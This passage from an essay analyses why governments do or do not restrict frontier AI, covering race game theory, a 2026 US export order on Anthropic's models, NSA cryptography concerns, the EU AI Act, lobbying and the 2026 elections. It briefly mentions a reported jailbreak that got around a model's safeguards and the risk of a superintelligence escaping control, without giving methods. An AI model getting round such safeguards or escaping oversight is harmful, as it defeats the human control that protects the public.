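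But anyone who believes this should also expect the race to be very dangerous. If a nuclear power saw that a rival was about to make its missiles useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres first, perhaps with conventional or cyber weapons. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat its own government if it escaped control, and the race would leave less time to prevent that. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to do away with elections and courts.

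The last danger does not threaten everyone equally, and a president or party leader who expected to be among those few people might see it as a reason to develop AI faster. The first two dangers are better reasons for a ruler to hold back.

How much better depends on the ruler's beliefs. In a simple example, a government gets 0 points if nobody builds superintelligence, +50 if it builds a controllable one first, −80 if its rival does, and −100 if the superintelligence escapes control. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

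| Chance that whoever builds it loses control | Rival holds back: race | Rival holds back: hold back too | Rival races: race | Rival races: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +35 | 0 | −24 | −82 |
| 33% | 0 | 0 | −43 | −87 |
| 50% | −25 | 0 | −58 | −90 |

When the chance is below one in three, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need to punish cheats. Above one in three, each government prefers to hold back if the other does too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Inspections may be enough here, because a government doesn't want to cheat if it can see that its rival has stopped.

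In both right-hand columns, a government whose rival is racing does better by racing than by holding back, even at a 50 per cent chance of disaster. That changes only if the government thinks that extinction is far worse than defeat and that its own stopping would reduce the danger, and few governments seem to believe both. Suppose one rated a loss of control at −1,000 and put the chance of it at 60 per cent if both sides raced and 50 per cent if only its rival did. Racing would then be worth −606 and stopping alone −540.

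Many officials probably accept neither side's premises. If AI strengthens a country gradually, as electricity did, no single model will determine which country dominates, and a government will want its industry to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman described this as the dominant view in American politics at the time. A government that holds this view has little reason to attack a rival's data centres or to sign a treaty.

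The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is meant for governments that already believe in the danger. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars. They would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty impossible to verify.

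The treaty would allow existing models to stay in use but cap training at 10²⁴ operations, so companies could not train new frontier models by current methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that members would give up economic gains from better AI, and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. The United States would lose the most, since it leads in AI and has invested the most in data centres. China would lose less because it is behind, but it might still refuse if it suspected American companies of secretly keeping stronger models.

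Katzke and Futerman were optimistic about verification because they expected a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. That expectation now seems doubtful, because the models with the greatest military value in 2026 came from companies that sell AI to the public and run them on the same kinds of chips as their civilian products.

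### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of those models on security grounds. Anthropic had given Mythos 5, its most powerful model, to selected organisations. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with the same underlying abilities and more safeguards.

Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power, sent the Trump administration a report about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Accounts differ on which model was jailbroken. An official told Axios that a company had jailbroken Mythos (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026), and RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, also names Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the concern to be about Fable. The administration asked Anthropic to hold the models back, without success.

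According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. Some American intelligence analysts also lost access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

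Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. An administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

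In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks proactively and fix them, according to the German broadcaster DW. The company also agreed to show the government new models before release, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and trained new filters that it expects to block the reported technique 99.9 per cent of the time.

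The danger described in Amazon's report was probably small. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* describes the abilities in the report as nothing new. Anthropic found that several other models could spot the same software flaws, including China's Kimi K2.7, so the order kept from China an ability that a Chinese model already had. But officials had only days to judge whether a more serious jailbreak would follow. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, which might take a few weeks.

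The episode is good evidence that a government can put security ahead of an AI company's profits. The Commerce Department issued its order even though hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The department needed no new law, though Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. An executive order earlier that month had made testing voluntary and deliberately avoided a licensing system, but the department created a licensing system for a single company within days of Fable's release.

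The Fable order is much weaker evidence about restricting training, because Anthropic could keep developing its next model throughout. The administration that issued it also did not want to hurt the industry, an official told Axios. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, complained that the office that had stopped Fable was letting high-end chips go to China for a cut of the sales. A longer order of the same kind could still slow development, because it would bar foreign nationals, including many AI researchers in the United States, from working with the newest models.

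### The cryptography request

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing models that were not yet public. The companies disclosed this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the government, and they said the public faced no immediate threat.

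*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been talking privately to officials since the summer. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the research. One fear was that China would steal the research. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the agency.

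The NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' joint statement mentions neither a request nor a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. But they defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing it would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. So although the companies certainly limited who could see the findings, it is less certain that anyone stopped looking for more.

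Even if the NSA did make the request, an AI company would give up little by complying, because breaking codes brings in little revenue and pausing that research would not delay its next model. The government also had a direct financial interest in slower progress on code-breaking, because faster progress means spending money on new encryption sooner. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems to new encryption, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion over a decade.

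The reported request would also have suited the NSA if it wanted to use the discoveries itself, because a small team that coordinated with the agency would have let it learn of any new weakness before other governments did. An intelligence service can want fewer people to have a capability while still wanting it for itself, and Defense One (2026) reported in August that the NSA was pushing to adopt AI faster.

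VandeHei makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, American officials already restrain releases more than their public statements suggest. But the arrangement depends on cooperation between a few officials and companies, and outsiders cannot tell how strict it is or whether officials treat competitors equally. A foreign government could not treat it as proof of American restraint either.

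### China's crackdown on its own companies

China has shown more willingness than the United States to accept large losses in the technology industry, though not for the sake of AI safety. In November 2020 its regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling more than $34 billion of shares, two days before what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. That July the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which destroyed most of an industry worth about $100 billion. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, lost about 90 per cent of its market value and dismissed 60,000 people.

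Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value between February and August 2021. An American president could hardly have continued the crackdown after that, for the reasons Block and Lindblom gave. Chinese leaders do not face elections, and state-owned banks can keep lending when private investors lose confidence. Foreigners had also bought many of the shares in New York, so they bore part of the loss, and the Chinese government did not have to answer to them.

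It still had limits. The economy grew by only 3 per cent in 2022, well short of the official target of about 5.5 per cent, and about a fifth of young people in cities were looking for work by that summer. Lockdowns and a property slump caused much of this, but the government could no longer risk frightening private employers as well. In March 2022, after about 16 months of government pressure, Liu He, a vice premier, promised an early end to the campaign and policies to support markets. Hong Kong's main index of technology shares rose 22 per cent that day.

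China's tutoring ban stayed in place, although enforcement later loosened. The ban was meant to make raising children cheaper and less stressful, which Chinese leaders cared about for reasons other than the economy. They gave up more easily on disciplining internet companies, whose investment and jobs they needed.

The crackdown also differed from a restriction on frontier AI in its target. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that the government was steering large technology companies towards fields such as AI and driverless cars. Investors in online shopping and tutoring lost money partly because officials wanted talent and capital to go into strategic technology. A halt to frontier training would hurt the industry that the crackdown was meant to help.

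China's leaders therefore have an unusual ability to restrict frontier AI, but a strong reason not to unless they come to share Tegmark's fear. The Party wants above all to keep power, and an AI that could organise people or command weapons without the Party's permission would threaten its power more directly than a fall in share prices would.

### Europe's position

European governments have less to lose from restricting frontier AI. The European Union's best-known frontier developer, Mistral in Paris, is far smaller than its American competitors. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Alphabet owns it and most of Google's data centres are elsewhere. If every frontier company stopped training, European pension funds would lose money on American shares, but few European workers would lose their jobs.

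But even a small national developer can change a government's position. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France's Mistral was only a few months old, and Germany had hopes for Aleph Alpha. The final law contained binding rules, but the strictest applied only to models above a size that hardly any had reached.

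The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, although its developer can argue otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

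| Date | Duties on the largest models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, such as the rules on AI used in hiring, but it did not propose changing this timetable. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales equal to Anthropic's annualised rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

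The EU's rules don't restrict training. A company that doesn't want to meet the conditions can finish its model in Texas, keep it out of Europe, and still use it to build the next one. It would give up a market of about 450 million people, which is why most large American developers signed the EU's voluntary code on how to follow the rules. The law cannot set the pace of development, but it can improve how companies test their models worldwide, since testing separately for each market would be wasteful.

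Britain has even less legal control. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the companies, which gives the government expertise but no power to stop a release. The institute worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch. In 2024 the government promised to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

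Europe has one powerful means of slowing frontier AI. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has kept these machines from China under American pressure. If it also withheld them from Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, it could eventually slow AI development everywhere. But doing so would devastate one of Europe's most valuable companies and start a serious dispute with the United States. European governments are therefore cautious about restricting ASML for the same reasons that Washington is cautious about restricting its own AI companies.

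### What one country's limit does to the others

If the United States alone restricted training, Chinese developers could win customers from American ones and perhaps take the lead. That would encourage a government that wanted profit or dominance to speed up, but one racing mainly out of fear would have less to fear. Chinese companies also learn from American methods and models, so they would have to make more of the next advances themselves. China could therefore speed up or slow down, depending on its government's motive, which American officials can only guess at.

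Countries have sometimes matched each other's restraint without a treaty, but not for long. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. When the three signed a ban on tests above ground in 1963, France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. Both were still trying to catch up, and a ban would have left them behind.

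A restriction also gives other governments evidence about the danger. If American leaders accepted a fall in share prices and risked their lead to stop training, Chinese leaders would have reason to think the Americans really were frightened. A European ban would be much less persuasive because Europe would give up so little.

The Fable order probably had the opposite effect. It shut out foreign governments, including Britain's, which had helped to test the model. In 1946 Congress ended the wartime sharing of nuclear secrets with Britain, whose scientists had helped to develop the bomb, and British ministers decided to build their own. Limiting foreign access leaves other countries as far behind as before and gives them a new reason to want a model that Washington can't switch off, whereas limiting training gives them less to catch up with.

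## Lobbying, officials' private interests and voters

A government may not restrict AI development even if slowing it would bring more revenue and safety, because individual officials and legislators make that decision, and companies can lobby them, fund their opponents or make them richer. Voters can also remove them from office, and in 2026 many voters wanted something quite different from what most of the companies' lobbyists requested.

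### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a restriction on training would cost each of five companies $10 billion and spare each of 340 million Americans an average of $300 in expected harm. The public would gain $102 billion and the companies would lose $50 billion. But it would be worth one company spending $100 million on lobbying if that made the restriction just over one percentage point less likely. A citizen who spent an evening writing to Congress would barely change the odds, and would get the $300 benefit anyway if enough other people wrote.

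George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) added that companies often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. An industry can therefore capture policy either by blocking a rule or by getting one that hurts its rivals more. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses both theories to argue against new AI laws. He would mostly leave the courts to apply existing law on fraud, injury and contracts, but this works only for harm a company can afford to pay for.

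Olson's theory also explains why opponents of data centres have done so well. The noise and power lines affect a few thousand neighbours, who have a lot at stake and live close enough to organise easily. The danger from a training run is spread over everyone, which makes it harder to organise opposition.

### Lobbying in Washington

Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Meta spends the most of the big technology companies, but its quarterly spending has hardly changed, going from $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million a year later (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

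The AI developers' lobbying is growing faster. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than Nvidia's $1.25 million, while OpenAI spent $1.2 million. These sums are tiny for such companies. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic brought in about as much in 15 minutes as it had spent on lobbying in three months. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for six large technology and AI companies that spring, or about three for every five members of Congress.

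The effect of this spending on policy is hard to show. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* suggests that the government rewarded the big spenders, and notes that Nvidia increased its lobbying spending sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million, in the period when the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced chips to China. But officials had other reasons for that decision, and Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls, was lobbying too. Disclosure forms also leave out a chief executive's meetings with the president, which may have influenced the decision more than Nvidia's lobbyists did.

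In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence American policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about, and 13 described direct advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned management of the information that reaches officials. The interviews are useful for deciding which kinds of influence to investigate, but they record what experts believe and can't measure how much influence companies have.

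In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed federal AI rules and requests for information. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should contain more evidence than other commenters'. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied more research and legal sources. So companies probably don't capture AI policy through written comments alone. The study could not cover private meetings, where companies don't need to cite sources.

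The companies' clearest defeat came in the Senate, over the House's ten-year ban on state AI laws. Senators first cut the ban to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal money, according to The Markup (2025). In July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump gave the industry part of what it wanted by using an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

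### Officials' own investments

David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI while remaining a technology investor, is the best-documented case of an official with private interests in AI. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules, that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI holdings to sell, and that the job had cost him money. He had sold many holdings before working on policy related to them, and ethics waivers allowed him to keep the rest.

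In May 2025 MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI companies, put $2 billion into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company the Trump family partly owns. World Liberty keeps the interest on the money backing the currency, which at 4 per cent would be $80 million a year. Two weeks later Trump announced a deal to let the United Arab Emirates buy large numbers of advanced AI chips. The *New York Times* investigated and found no evidence that one deal was made in exchange for the other. The White House said there was no conflict of interest because Trump's children manage his assets. The criminal law that bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances exempts the president.

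Members of Congress may own and trade shares in AI companies if they disclose the trades within 45 days. In December 2024 Paul Pelosi, the husband of the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, used options to buy 50,000 Nvidia shares, then worth more than $6 million. Her office has long said that she owns no shares and takes no part in his trades. In August 2024 she had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks. Her role as the representative for San Francisco, where many AI companies are based, would explain her opposition at least as well as her husband's investments.

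A member of Congress with $1 million in Nvidia shares would lose $200,000 if a restriction cut the share price by a fifth, which is more than the job's annual salary of $174,000. But each member has only one of 535 votes. Private holdings are more worrying in an adviser or a president, who can decide a question like chip exports almost alone.

### The rival campaign funds

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation under a single national law. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife are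 among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the nonprofit was barred by Anthropic from spending the company's gift on elections, although such a gift frees other donors' money for that purpose. Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

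AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. The table combines Stan's figures with those in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | What the AI funds spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
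| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; a group favouring regulation: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
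| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, who favours AI regulation |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |

Leading the Future's only big success was Bores's defeat, which gained it little in policy. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor, backed him with $10 million, according to Fortune (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, replied in an article on Encode AI's website that you "only need to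 spin when you don't succeed."

Donors may care less about defeating one candidate than about frightening the others. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the view that whichever side won would use its victories as a threat. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a limit on AI training has to consider the $8 million spent against Bores, even though a colleague of Bores with similar opinions won the seat.

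The networks' success rates are weak evidence of their power. Leading the Future follows the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that claimed to have backed winners in about 92 per cent of its races. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 close races. Sledge found that by late October the AI networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races.

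Their losses are weak evidence too, because Democrats won both chambers, so most funds that backed Republicans in close races were likely to lose. Gioino (2026) reports in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that two billionaires lost their own races elsewhere. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was talking about congressional races, but a company may get more for its money in US state races, where far less is spent per seat. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials who favour AI.

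### What voters want, and how much they care

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development. A poll of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute that autumn found that 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none at all. The institute campaigns for that position, so its choice of question deserves some suspicion, but the Gallup survey does not have this problem and found an even larger majority.

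Neither poll asked people what they would give up to slow AI. Someone who favours slower AI in a survey may change their mind if their pension falls. Few people had thought of AI as a reason to vote for anyone. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly any mentioned AI.

Data centres gave voters a more immediate reason to care. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that by early September campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres, and that both parties had run them. That was under half a per cent of the nearly $11 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had projected for all political advertising in the 2026 cycle, although most campaigns do much of their advertising after September.

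Restrictions on data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot votes. These votes are better evidence of public opinion on the issue than the Senate results, because ballot measures carry no party label. But such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. In a national Pew survey in March, only about a third of Americans said data centres did more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local life (Fortune (2026)).

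Candidates who promised limits on data centres did well. Annie Andrews, who called her opponent "Data Center Darline", won South Carolina's Senate seat. In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) says the exemption may cost $3.3 billion. Texas voters were angry that the state was giving money to data centres while closing schools, so the state had both a financial and an electoral reason to restrict them. Democrats gained nationally, so it is impossible to say how many votes the issue won, but it did not stop these candidates from winning in conservative states.

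No candidate has yet campaigned on a promise to stop frontier training. Rutinel and Bores came closest by supporting AI safety rules. One won, and the other lost to someone who supported the same rules. A legislator can conclude that it is possible to support such rules and still win. It is unknown whether voters would reward a candidate for proposing a training limit that left voters worse off in some way.

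### The dispute over the companies' request

In 2026 much of the AI industry's leadership appeared to shift toward supporting limits on AI development. AI company employees asked in July for the tools to pace frontier AI, and several company heads called for a slowdown in September. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collects the first reactions, many of which amounted to "you could just stop". It points out that when a company blames competitive pressure, outsiders take this to mean that it does not want to stop making money while its rivals continue.

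Adam Thierer, a longtime opponent of new technology rules, called it outrageous for the two leading American labs to seek limits on the whole sector. In October 2025, Sacks had similarly accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". If safety paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic could cover it with under three hours of sales, while a start-up with $20 million in annual sales would have to spend all its revenue on it.

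Legislators can avoid harming small companies by exempting them from regulation. Amodei replied to Sacks that California's 2025 safety law, which Anthropic supported, places its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers.

The argument over open-weight models is harder to settle. Their developers publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run or change it. Customers who can do that have less need to pay Anthropic or OpenAI. In July 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter asking the government to protect such models. OpenAI signed after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign. Amodei then wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning them, and that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing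 about terrorists or hackers. He asked instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

A test that treats open and closed models equally could still ban many open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary, but nobody can recall published weights, and users can train the safeguards out of them. A strict test would therefore favour Anthropic's business model. It would also be the right test if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because open versions would have more trouble passing it precisely because they are more dangerous.

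The critics also have financial interests, though neither side's motives show who is right about the danger. Nvidia sells chips to developers of both kinds of model, Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups that build on open weights, and Sacks is an investor too.

Accusations of capture have also been wrong before. Many opponents of SB 1047 called it an attempt by big AI companies to control the market, but three of the largest, OpenAI, Meta and Google, opposed the bill, as the blog Astral Codex Ten points out. These companies would hardly have fought a law meant to protect them. Musk's xAI supported the bill, and Anthropic came to favor it after legislators accepted some of its changes. California's governor vetoed it in September 2024.

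### Telling sincere requests from self-serving ones

A company's support for a rule is good evidence of sincerity only if a selfish company would have opposed it. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or selfish. If a sincere company would support a rule 95 per cent of the time and a selfish one 90 per cent, the company's support should raise the observer's estimate that it is sincere only from 50 to 51 per cent. If the figures were 80 and 10 per cent, the estimate should rise to 89 per cent.

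| Rule that a leading developer might support | Who would lose most | Would a selfish leader support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls on chip sales to China | Nvidia and Chinese developers | Yes |
| Safety tests for all capable models | Open-weight developers | Probably |
| A ban on training runs above a size it has already used, with existing models exempt | Rivals that are behind | Yes |
| A ceiling on capability at the level of its own best model | The leader, as rivals catch up | Probably not |
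| Full liability for any damage its models do | The companies with the most users and money | No |

A limit on new training that left existing models on sale (the middle row) could preserve the leader's advantage for years, even though it looks like a sacrifice. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set such a limit. They work for a nonprofit that wants the industry to stop, so a rule can benefit the leading companies even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

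Companies' positions on capability ceilings are more revealing. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's Kaplan have both shown interest in common ceilings, which counts in their favour. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed would also first restrain whichever company was ahead. But companies risk little by

proposing a limit before a legislature is about to pass it, and how they act at that stage will be much better evidence.

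Selfish and sincere companies may also both want a joint slowdown. In the earlier racing example, if the hazard is above 3 per cent, a company that asks for a joint slowdown is both protecting its profits and telling the truth. The request would distinguish a sincere company from a selfish one only if the hazard were below that level.

Company leaders' spending is better evidence of what they want than their signatures, because it is harder to fake. Anthropic has funded a group that wants stronger rules, which fits its public position, though rules written with its help could also benefit it. OpenAI's record is more mixed, because Altman supported the September call while Brockman was one of the main donors to Leading the Future. Brockman's gifts were personal, however, and a person can consistently favour both a joint slowdown and a single national law. Leading the Future's own explanation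 is less convincing, because its representative told CNBC that it supported the RAISE Act even though it had spent about $8 million to defeat the law's co-author.

Lobbying records give limited evidence of companies' aims, because companies have to list only the subjects and bills they lobbied on, not what they asked for. Gold reports that AI labs were lobbying on antitrust in the third quarter of 2026. Rivals that agree to slow down together might break antitrust law, so a lab that sincerely wanted a slowdown could need an exemption, but so would labs that wanted to divide up the market. Congress could make the difference visible by requiring companies to publish the changes they request to each bill.

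## What governments have imposed, and what makes a restriction last

Between October 2023 and December 2026, American governments adopted about half a dozen measures on frontier AI. None limits how capable a model a company may train. A governor vetoed the one bill that would have set conditions for starting a training run.

### Six measures in three years

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had reached that threshold yet. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and the Commerce Department never finished the detailed reporting rule.

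California's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024, SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check who their biggest customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later he signed a lighter one by the same senator, SB 53, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws.

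The table draws on the comparison of AI rules in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and adds the federal measures.

| Measure | Main duties | Cost to developers | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | Report large training runs and test results | Staff time | None |
| California SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Safety plan and shutdown ability before training; audits; incident reports within 72 hours | Auditors, legal risk, possible delays | Conditions on starting a run, but no ceiling |
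| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Staff time; fines of up to $1 million | None |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Much the same | None |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as California, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | Auditors' fees and access | None |
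| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary | Auditors and safety staff | None |

These are small costs for the companies concerned. A fine of $1 million is about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate.

The California and New York laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above that threshold in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. More efficient training could produce equally capable models with fewer operations, and the laws would not cover them unless someone updated the threshold.

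The Trump administration briefly considered a binding rule in spring 2026, after Anthropic reported that its Mythos model could find thousands of software flaws on its own. Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, spoke of an order under which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe." But the order Trump issued in June made testing voluntary.

The September accord was also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At its unveiling, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported that in December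 the White House gave the six companies until the end of the month to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that misses these dates risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure, but not a fine.

### Why the stricter bills failed

CSIS concludes that the most demanding US state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The drafting history supports this. New York legislators removed mandatory audits from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California legislators added mandatory audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped them from the final version. None of the newer bills included SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

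Still, the finding rests on very few cases. CSIS compared six US state bills, two of which were still pending, and SB 1047 was the only one that had clearly failed. Both chambers of California's legislature passed it, and it failed only because the governor vetoed it. Illinois also kept the mandatory audits that California and New York dropped, although Anthropic supported that bill. And a law can resemble industry practice without industry having dictated it. CSIS describes companies, academics and campaigners working on company policies, US state bills and the European code at the same time, often with the same people involved.

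Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. That was probably not his deciding reason, since he later signed a law that was at least as narrow.

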